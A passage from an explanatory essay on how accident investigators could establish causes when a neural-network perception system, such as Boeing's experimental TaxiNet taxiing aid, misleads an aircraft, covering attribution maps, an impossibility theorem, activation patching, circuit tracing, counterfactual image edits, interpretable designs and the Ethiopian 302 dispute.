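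| Normal network's map of a picture with the tag, against the same perfect map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty network's map against the normal network's, for pictures without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

In the top row, all four methods marked the tag when the network relied on it. But the normal network's map marked the tag almost as strongly, even though that network ignored it. An investigator therefore learns little from a map that highlights the repair in the landing picture, because the map might highlight the repair even if the network ignored it. Comparing it with the map of a network known to ignore repairs would help, but investigators are unlikely to have one.

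Adebayo and colleagues read the bottom row as evidence that the methods do not reveal a fault when the user sees only pictures without the cue. This is clearly right for guided backpropagation. The other three maps differed noticeably between the two networks, so the figures alone don't show that a user would miss the fault. But a user normally has only one network and, without a healthy copy for comparison, would not notice that its maps are somewhat different.

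Stronger evidence came from 200 people who rated, from 1 to 5, how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed network for use. Some saw explanations and others saw only predictions, and the researchers warned half of the groups about possible irrelevant cues. Without a warning, the median rating for the faulty network was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among those who saw explanations, which was lower but not a rejection. With a warning, only TCAV brought the median down to 2. In TCAV, the user supplies examples of a concept, such as stripes, and the method tests whether the network's output depends on that concept.

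*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some methods may detect unknown cues. But it also compares explanations from faulty and normal networks, so it is more useful for choosing a method in the laboratory than for examining the only network that flew.

Investigators have an advantage over the engineers in this study because the accident picture probably contains whatever misled the network. Once they suspect the right thing, they are in the situation described in the top row. A repair, like the hospital tag, has a definite place in the picture. A film of water or glare from a low sun is more like the blurred background, which changes a large area slightly. All the attribution methods struggled with the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

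### An impossibility theorem

These experiments leave open the possibility that a better complete scoring method would succeed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods cannot reliably answer some basic questions about a network. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP. Its members have two properties:

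- They are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
- They are linear, meaning that if the network is simply a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score is the score of its own function.

The theorem concerns how the output behaves when one input changes within some range around its real value. For example, a user might ask whether a darker repair would increase or decrease the error. The theorem requires that the input can vary within that range and that some of the baseline lies outside it, as an all-black picture normally does. The set of possible networks must also include ones that combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately sized networks built from units like those described in the first section meet this condition, because their outputs consist of straight-line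 pieces.

Under these conditions, a user who sees only the score can do no better than guess whether a network's error is rising or falling. For any rule based on the score, the success rates on the hardest network with rising error and the hardest network with falling error add up to at most 100 per cent, which tossing a coin also achieves.

The proof relies on the freedom to change a network far from the real picture. Consider networks with one input, the darkness of the repair, which is 2 on the accident approach, and a baseline of 0. The error of network A rises by 3 metres per unit, from 0 at the baseline to 6 at the real value. The error of network B climbs steeply to 8 metres at a darkness of 1 and then falls to 6 at a darkness of 2. Completeness fixes the score in both cases:

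score = f(2) − f(0) = 6 − 0 = 6

A slightly darker repair would increase A's error and reduce B's, but their scores are identical. One can build a network with any behaviour near 2 and any score by adjusting the curve near the baseline. The result extends to many inputs if we choose networks that ignore every input except one, because linearity then forces the method to give the same score as in the one-input case.

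The theorem covers the worst case, so some scores can still be correct. The score of 6, for example, correctly gives the effect of removing the repair altogether from either network. A score no longer gives this effect correctly once inputs interact, as wetness and darkness did in the toy landing aid. For very small changes, the plain gradient is always correct, so the simplest method works better for these changes than the more elaborate ones.

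Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the worst case occurs in real networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then used each method's scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. The researchers treated each pixel as a separate input, so the results may be too pessimistic for investigators who score whole objects.

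They propose instead running the network many times on changed inputs, and they calculated how many runs are enough for networks whose output cannot change too abruptly. By their formula, five random trials are enough to detect, at least 92 per cent of the time, whether a change of up to 5 per cent in one input can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If ten inputs change together, the number rises to roughly 20,000. A landing aid that handles ten pictures a second would need a little over half an hour to run that many, and the answer would come from the network's actual behaviour.

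### The missing aviation data

None of these experiments used data from an aircraft. The networks classified photographs, X-rays, digits, news articles and loan applicants, or played video games. Sources of error in a runway picture, such as standing water, tyre marks and low sun, may affect the methods differently.

Aviation researchers use these methods. Cantero and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP have been applied to networks that predict when aircraft parts need maintenance, and that LIME has been applied to unusual signals from spacecraft. They conclude that such techniques can ensure models are interpretable. Their examples show that engineers can produce explanations for aerospace networks, but supporting that conclusion would require tests with a known right answer, like the ones with the hospital tag.

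Research on certification had a similar gap. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020, with an emphasis on transport. They found little variety in the data and model types, and that researchers mostly studied explainability separately from related subjects such as robustness and uncertainty. In a simple aviation test, a laboratory could train a landing network to rely on dark repairs, give its weights and some pictures to investigators who did not know about the fault, and see whether any method led them to it.

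### Changing the network's internal state

Attribution methods relate the output to the input and leave out the steps between them. Activation patching, a method widely used on language models, tests those steps by experiment. For the landing aid, investigators would run the network on the accident picture and on the same picture with the repair painted out, saving the internal state from both runs. They would then run the accident picture again, replacing one group of internal values with those from the run without the repair. If the estimate fell from eight metres to about one, that group would carry most of the repair's effect.

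Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this approach to find where a language model stored facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They disturbed the values representing the name until the model no longer answered correctly, then restored the original internal values one place at a time to see which restored the answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, later found that the places this method identified did not indicate which layer engineers should edit to change the fact. After an accident, a manufacturer could therefore locate the part of the network that carried an error and still not know which part to change.

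Circuit tracing is meant to map the whole route from input to output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a substitute for part of a language model, with units that correspond to recognisable ideas more often than the original's do, and traced which units influenced which others for a particular prompt. The largest substitute predicted the same next word as the original model in only about half of cases, so the tracing produces a hypothesis that researchers have to test on the original.

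A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), contains such tests. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the traced route passed through units for Texas on the way to "Austin". The researchers replaced the Texas values with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step was real. However, they reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Investigators of the landing aid would have to train a substitute for its network and check that the substitute also gave eight metres right for the accident picture. Even then, the method might not give a satisfying explanation for that picture.

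When a trace succeeds, other traces may also fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of this research lead to a single explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, several interpretations could fit the same part, and different algorithms could match the internal state equally well under intervention. The result does not show how often this happens in larger networks, but they have many more parts that could serve as alternatives.

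For example, suppose the landing aid's estimate is the larger of two internal values, a and b. Both are 8 for the accident picture and 1 for the picture without the repair.

| Experiment | a | b | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident picture | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Accident picture, with a from the clean run | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Accident picture, with b from the clean run | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Clean picture | 1 | 1 | 1 |
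| Clean picture, with a from the accident run | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Clean picture, with b from the accident run | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Correcting a or b alone leaves the error unchanged, which suggests that neither matters. Inserting the faulty value of either one into the clean run reproduces the whole error, which suggests that each is enough to cause it. One engineer could attribute the error entirely to a and another entirely to b, and both explanations would reproduce the estimates for the two pictures. Correcting both values together would show that they are duplicates, but nobody can try every combination in a network with millions of values.

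The uncertainty about a and b does not extend to the repair, because painting it out gives an estimate of one metre under any of the explanations. The uncertainty does affect what the manufacturer should do next, because retraining the network until a behaved correctly would leave the same error in b.

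## TaxiNet: from a learned controller's failure to a causal finding

Researchers have spent several years looking for failures in a real network that resembles the imagined landing aid. TaxiNet is an experimental system that Boeing developed, under a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, to keep an aircraft on the centreline while it taxis. A camera on the right wing photographs the pavement ahead. From each picture the network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft and the line in degrees. A conventional controller steers by these two numbers. *SAVER* (2024) gives the rule for one version:

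steering angle = −0.74 × cross-track error − 0.44 × heading error

If the network estimates that an aircraft is four metres to the right of the centreline and parallel to it, the controller turns the nosewheel about three degrees to the left.

Several networks are called TaxiNet or do the same task. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied one with 24 layers. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a version with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable numbers, while *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) used one with 32 units and images of 8 by 16 pixels. A failure in one is not evidence about the others. The main failure searches ran in X-Plane, a flight simulator, so no real aircraft left a runway.

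### How researchers found its failures

Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this requirement in more than 4,000 simulated runs of 30 seconds, which varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. Because some runs began up to eight metres off the line, the aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and then had to stay there. It did so in 55.2 per cent of the runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

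The network did badly in the early morning, and it steered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear. It also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the pictures were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and faded under cloud, so they repeated the runs with the simulator's shadows switched off. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared. A tyre mark, which an investigator might well have suspected first, had a negligible effect.

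To find out whether the network or the controller caused the failures, the team repeated the failed runs but gave the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate. Every run passed, so the network's errors were responsible for all the failures.

Random runs can miss a failure that occurs only from a few starting positions. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, searched more systematically. They divided a 150-metre stretch of runway into a grid of just over a million combinations of sideways position, distance and heading. For each one they rendered the camera picture, ran the network and recorded the steering command. They could then work out where the aircraft would go from any starting point and how close it would come to the danger zone, which began ten metres from the centreline:

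V = the smallest value of (10 − |distance from the centreline|) along the path

An aircraft that strays 7 metres at its worst has a V of 3, and one that strays 12 metres has a V of −2. Every starting point with a V of zero or less counts as unsafe. The search took about 6.5 hours, while the researchers estimated that simulating a separate run from each point would have taken 67.5 days.

The unsafe region was unusually large 110 metres along the runway. When the researchers followed one path from there, the aircraft steered towards a marking at the side of the runway as if it were the centreline, and ended up off the runway. They covered the marking with a patch of the runway's colour, and the aircraft then taxied successfully. A random search needed an average of 145 simulations to find this failure once. However, the grid would miss a fault that appears only between two neighbouring points.

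Other studies measured the network without looking for the cause of a particular failure. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table of error rates from 11,108 pictures, and used a program called a model checker to calculate how likely the aircraft was to leave the taxiway. In one of their three heading classes, the network was right for 67.5 per cent of the pictures. *SAVER* reports that, with random noise in every picture, an aircraft starting five metres off the line could not get within a metre of it with 90 per cent likelihood over the next 100 metres. *VeriX* (2022) addressed attribution by looking for a set of points in a picture such that changing all the others within limits provably leaves the output almost unchanged. For a small taxiing network, these points lay mostly on the centreline. That is reassuring about the pictures shown, but it could not have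 revealed a side marking that misled a different network at one place on the runway.

### One failure as an investigation

Suppose a small aircraft with a system like TaxiNet is taxiing at five metres a second, with three metres of pavement to spare on each side of its wheels. It drifts off the edge and its nose gear collapses. A line from an earlier layout is still visible beside the current centreline. The recorder worked, and investigators know the aircraft's true position from its tyre tracks and satellite navigation data. Every figure in the table is invented.

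| Step | Result | What a report could then state |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the recorded picture | The estimate is again 4.0 m wrong | "The network's estimate was 4.0 metres in error, and the recorded input reproduces the error." |
| Draw an attribution map | The old line scores highest, the wing's shadow second | Nothing as a finding; the analysis can explain why investigators tested the line |
| Paint out the old line | The error falls to 0.5 m | "With the old line removed from the picture, the error fell to 0.5 metres." |
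| Paint out an equal patch elsewhere | The error is 3.8 m | "The old line probably accounted for most of the error." |
| Check the training data | 12 of 60,000 pictures contain an abandoned line | "The training data included very few abandoned markings." |
| Check the declared operating conditions | They require a visible centreline and do not mention other lines | "The system was operating within its declared conditions." |

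Investigators have to find out why the network gave this output, whether the output led to the accident, and why the fault got through the system's design and approval. These steps are more useful for answering some of these questions than others.

### Why the network gave this output

Reproducing the error by replaying the picture through the network on the ground links the error to the combination of that picture and that network. If the network gave the right position in the replay, the report could state only that the output in the aircraft had been wrong.

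The map only suggests what to test next, so its scores would not belong among the findings of any of the three boards. In Fremont and colleagues' study, for example, it was reasonable to suspect the tyre mark, and only a test showed that it hardly mattered.

Painting out the old line reduces the error from 4.0 metres to 0.5. The remaining half metre needs no special explanation, since the version of TaxiNet that Păsăreanu and colleagues studied had an average error of about 1.2 metres. The network might have reacted to the patch itself rather than to the loss of the line. But in the control edit, a patch of the same size elsewhere changes the error by only 0.2 metres, so painting alone does not explain the fall.

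A single control patch is weak evidence because it might cover a part of the picture that has no influence. Investigators could try 100 patches in random positions on the pavement. If none changed the error as much as the patch over the old line, the chance of an unimportant position producing that result would be about one in 101. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017) used a similar control on a network that steers a car. Shifting the objects that a map had highlighted changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole picture, and shifting everything else changed it far less.

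If most of the pictures from the aircraft's last seconds gave these results, the ATSB could reasonably conclude that the old line meets its test for having influenced the estimate. The BEA could list the line's effect among the causes or contributing factors, but only once investigators had linked the estimate itself to the accident.

### Whether the output led to the accident

The estimate affects the aircraft only through the controller. If the error stays at 4.0 metres, the controller keeps steering until the estimated position is zero, which leaves the aircraft 4.0 metres to one side. By rough arithmetic from the published rule, the wheels reach the pavement's edge, three metres out, a little over nine seconds and about 47 metres after the error begins. With the old line painted out, the aircraft settles half a metre from the centreline and stays on the pavement, but with the control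 patch it still runs off.

The same error would have been harmless on a taxiway with five metres to spare, so investigators cannot infer an output's effect from its size. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) separates a deviation from its effect in a safety model of autonomous taxiing, which treats exceeding the permitted distance from the centreline as the hazard and leaving the runway as a possible consequence.

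The constant error is a simplification, because the old line would move across the picture as the aircraft drifted. A replay cannot show where the aircraft would have gone with different steering, so investigators would have to repeat the accident in a simulator, once with the line and once without. They should also run it with the true position in place of the estimate, as Fremont and colleagues did. If the aircraft still ran off, the fault would lie in the controller, the brakes or the wind. Chakraborty and Bansal found that some starting positions were unsafe even with a perfect network, because the aircraft was already too close to the edge and pointing the wrong way. If an accident began from such a position, a wrong estimate would not be its cause.

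If the simulations agree, the ATSB could name the wrong position estimate as a contributing factor. The BEA could write that the aircraft left the taxiway because the automated system was following an incorrect position. The NTSB could include the estimate in its probable cause, but its Tempe report suggests that the probable cause might begin with whoever was supposed to be watching.

### Why design and approval let it through

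The count of training pictures gives investigators a plausible reason for the fault, but it doesn't establish that the shortage caused it. To test that, the manufacturer would have to train new networks with more abandoned lines in the data and see whether they made the same error. Even the results of this test could mislead investigators. Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on a broader set of pictures and raised its pass rate from 55 to 82 per cent. When they continued training that network with extra pictures of the runway intersection, where it still failed, the rate fell to 73 per cent. Anyone who treated that result as a test of cause might have concluded that a lack of intersection pictures had nothing to do with the failures there.

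The safest finding is therefore about the testing process. A report could state that the manufacturer's tests did not include abandoned markings, which is a matter of record, and that including them would probably have exposed the fault. Investigators can easily check the second claim by running the original network on pictures of abandoned markings. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* gives two of the many initiating causes in its safety model, a controller malfunction and centreline markings that nobody can see. If a hazard analysis considered only missing markings, testers would have no reason to include misleading ones.

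Average error rates can hide this fault from a certifier. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' model, each picture's error is drawn independently from the table. For one heading class, the network gave a particular wrong answer 37.7 per cent of the time, so under the model five such errors in a row would have a probability of less than one per cent. But if a marking or shadow causes the error, that marking or shadow is still there in the next picture, and five errors in a row may be nearly as likely as one. The researchers do state that their results assume independent samples and unchanging conditions.

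The recommendation depends on whether the taxiway was within the system's operating conditions. If it had been outside them, investigators would ask why nothing stopped the crew from using the system. Since it was inside, they would ask the manufacturer to narrow the conditions or correct the network. Narrowing them is hard because the network fails in different places at different times of day. Chakraborty and Bansal found that where the side marking misled the network in the morning, the aircraft taxied safely at night, because the marking was too dark to mislead the network. Eighty metres farther on, from a different starting position, the aircraft failed at night because the centreline was too dim, but succeeded in the morning. A rule allowing only daylight use would have prevented the second failure but not the first.

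Investigators could also ask why the design had no protection against a wrong estimate, as the NTSB did with Uber. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) tests one such protection on a small robot on a simulated taxiway, where a separate layer restricts the steering commands to allow for errors in the estimated position. A board can cite the absence of a known protection in a finding without understanding the network.

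### Unrealistic edits and duplicate causes

A grey patch in a photograph is the easiest edit to criticise, because any change in the output may be a reaction to the strange patch. Chakraborty and Bansal ran a better test by blending the daytime marking into the night picture at several strengths and leaving the rest unchanged. The error in the position estimate fell as the marking grew dimmer, and a steady relationship like this is harder to dismiss in that way. Switching off shadows in a simulator is cleaner still, because the simulator redraws the whole scene consistently.

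Testing Chakraborty and Bansal's network in X-Plane was fair because it had learned from X-Plane pictures. A network trained on real photographs might behave differently in the simulator, so investigators would first have to show that it makes the same error on the simulated scene as it did in the accident. They could avoid this problem by covering the old line on the real taxiway and sending another aircraft past it at the same time of day.

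Testing one suspect at a time can also clear a real cause. Suppose the edits had given these results instead:

| Painted out | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 m |
| Old line | 3.9 m |
| Wing's shadow | 3.8 m |
| Both | 0.5 m |

Either feature is enough to cause the error, so removing one changes almost nothing. Under the ATSB's definition, neither would count as a contributing factor by itself, because the accident would probably have happened without it. A sensible report would name both features and explain that either would have been sufficient, since it would be absurd to report that nothing in the picture had mattered. Investigators who had identified ten features could test all 1,024 combinations in less than two minutes at ten pictures a second, but someone would first have to think of the right ten features and make a believable edit for each.

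### Who holds the network

All of this work depends on access, and the TaxiNet studies show what each kind allows. Păsăreanu and colleagues needed only to run the network to build their table of error rates, but they had to look inside it to build a guard that rejects doubtful pictures. They had no access to the training data, which was one reason they could not use standard checks.

Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers in Fremont's team an early version of TaxiNet without describing its training images, so that they would not know in advance where the gaps in those images were. They found the failures anyway. Boeing then disclosed the training details, and the Berkeley researchers trained their own version, which gave qualitatively the same results. Outsiders could therefore identify what triggered an error without the training data, but they would have needed the data to answer the third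 question, about design and approval.

An investigation authority's legal right to the weights is not much use without the software and computer that run them, so the manufacturer may have to do the work, as Airbus did for Qantas 72. Investigators can check the manufacturer's replay against the recorded estimate, but they have no recording to check the network's response to an edited picture, because that picture never existed in flight. So tests with edited pictures are the ones investigators most need to run themselves, on a sealed copy of the network whose fingerprint matches the one in the recorder. A supplier worried about trade secrets could provide a program that runs the network without revealing its weights, but investigators could not then study its internal state.

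### Does a causal finding need an inner explanation?

The investigation so far has found what misled the network but not how the network turned an old line into a wrong position. Some people would regard the work as finished, because a causal finding is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and investigators can test such claims directly by replay with edited pictures. Accident boards have made findings without such an explanation before. The ATSB stated the cause of the Qantas 72 accident without knowing what went wrong in the data unit's processor, and the BEA made findings about the pilots of Air France 447 without explaining what happened in their brains. It would be strange to demand more for a neural network, on which investigators can repeat an experiment thousands of times.

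Testing shows only how the network responds to the cases investigators try. They would have to test a yellow hose, a tar-filled crack and a painted line of another width separately to learn whether each would also mislead the network, and the next accident may involve something nobody thought to test.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by building an interpretable system instead. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. She also disputes the common belief that opaque models are more accurate. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one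 performs as well.

A taxiing system designed this way might use a learned detector to list the painted lines in the picture, a written rule to choose one, and ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's distance from it. The recorder could store the list and the choice. Investigators of the imagined accident would see at once that the system had chosen the old line, and could read the rule it had followed. The manufacturer could then repair that rule, as Airbus repaired its own.

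The detector would still be a network. If it failed to list the current centreline, the log would show the omission but not the reason, as in Tempe. Rudin's strongest examples are models that work from tables of facts, such as a defendant's age and record. She also describes image networks that justify a classification by pointing to similar parts of training pictures, but nobody appears to have shown that such a design can steer an aircraft as well as an opaque one. Her argument is still a good reason for a certifier to ask what a manufacturer gained by using a single network for the whole task.

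Others hope to explain the networks that manufacturers already build. If researchers could show that TaxiNet represents any long pale stripe with the same internal values as the centreline, investigators could predict failures at untested airfields and might find triggers that nobody had thought to paint out. The guard that Păsăreanu and colleagues used is a modest step in this direction. It checks each picture against rules extracted from the network, and 82.1 per cent of their pictures passed. It can flag a doubtful picture, but it does not explain an error. The tracing methods described in the previous section go further, but they are not yet reliable enough to settle the matter.

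Investigators therefore do not need an explanation of the network's inner workings to find that the old line led to the wrong estimate, or that the estimate led to the accident. Such an explanation would be most valuable for the recommendation that follows, because the manufacturer has to know how far the fault extends before it can claim to have removed it. Without one, a board can still recommend tests with many kinds of misleading marking, but it should say that these tests may not cover every trigger.

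### Ethiopian 302: known logic, disputed causes

Investigators who had a complete explanation of the software might still disagree about the cause of a crash. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The left angle-of-attack reading had risen to 74.5 degrees while the right one stayed near 15. The MCAS software, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to lower the nose when the angle seemed too high, relied on the left sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

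Engineers had written MCAS as rules, and the investigators agreed on what it did. The Ethiopian authority's final report of December 2022 gave the most probable cause as the repeated MCAS commands that resulted from the false reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The report's ten contributing factors focused on the design of MCAS and on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The BEA (2023) wrote in a press release that it shared the Ethiopian analysis of MCAS's contribution.

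BEA's objection concerned the crew. In comments on its web page *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, the bureau asked for five more contributing factors. Four were that the pilots had not followed the procedures for a stall warning and unreliable airspeed before MCAS first activated, had kept trying to engage the autopilot, had made too little use of the electric trim and had not reduced thrust. The fifth was that the airline had relied on a tablet system to inform pilots about MCAS after the earlier Lion Air crash, without checking that they had understood. The NTSB also wanted more attention to the crew, and it published its comments itself. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* quotes John Lauber, a former NTSB member, who thought the narrow focus on Boeing meant missing other safety lessons.

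The flight data recorder had not stored two warnings, one that the pilots' airspeed displays disagreed and one that their altitude displays disagreed. Investigators established by calculation that both warnings had appeared, and confirmed this in a Boeing engineering simulator. The BEA inferred that the pilots most probably had not noticed the warnings, because neither mentioned them on the voice recording.

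Two boards could disagree in the same way about the taxiing accident. A pilot on board would have had about nine seconds to see the aircraft drifting and take over. One board might name the wrong estimate as the cause and say the design should not have relied on the pilot as the last defence. Another might also list the pilot's failure to intervene as a cause. Replaying the network could not settle the disagreement, because both boards would agree about what the network did.
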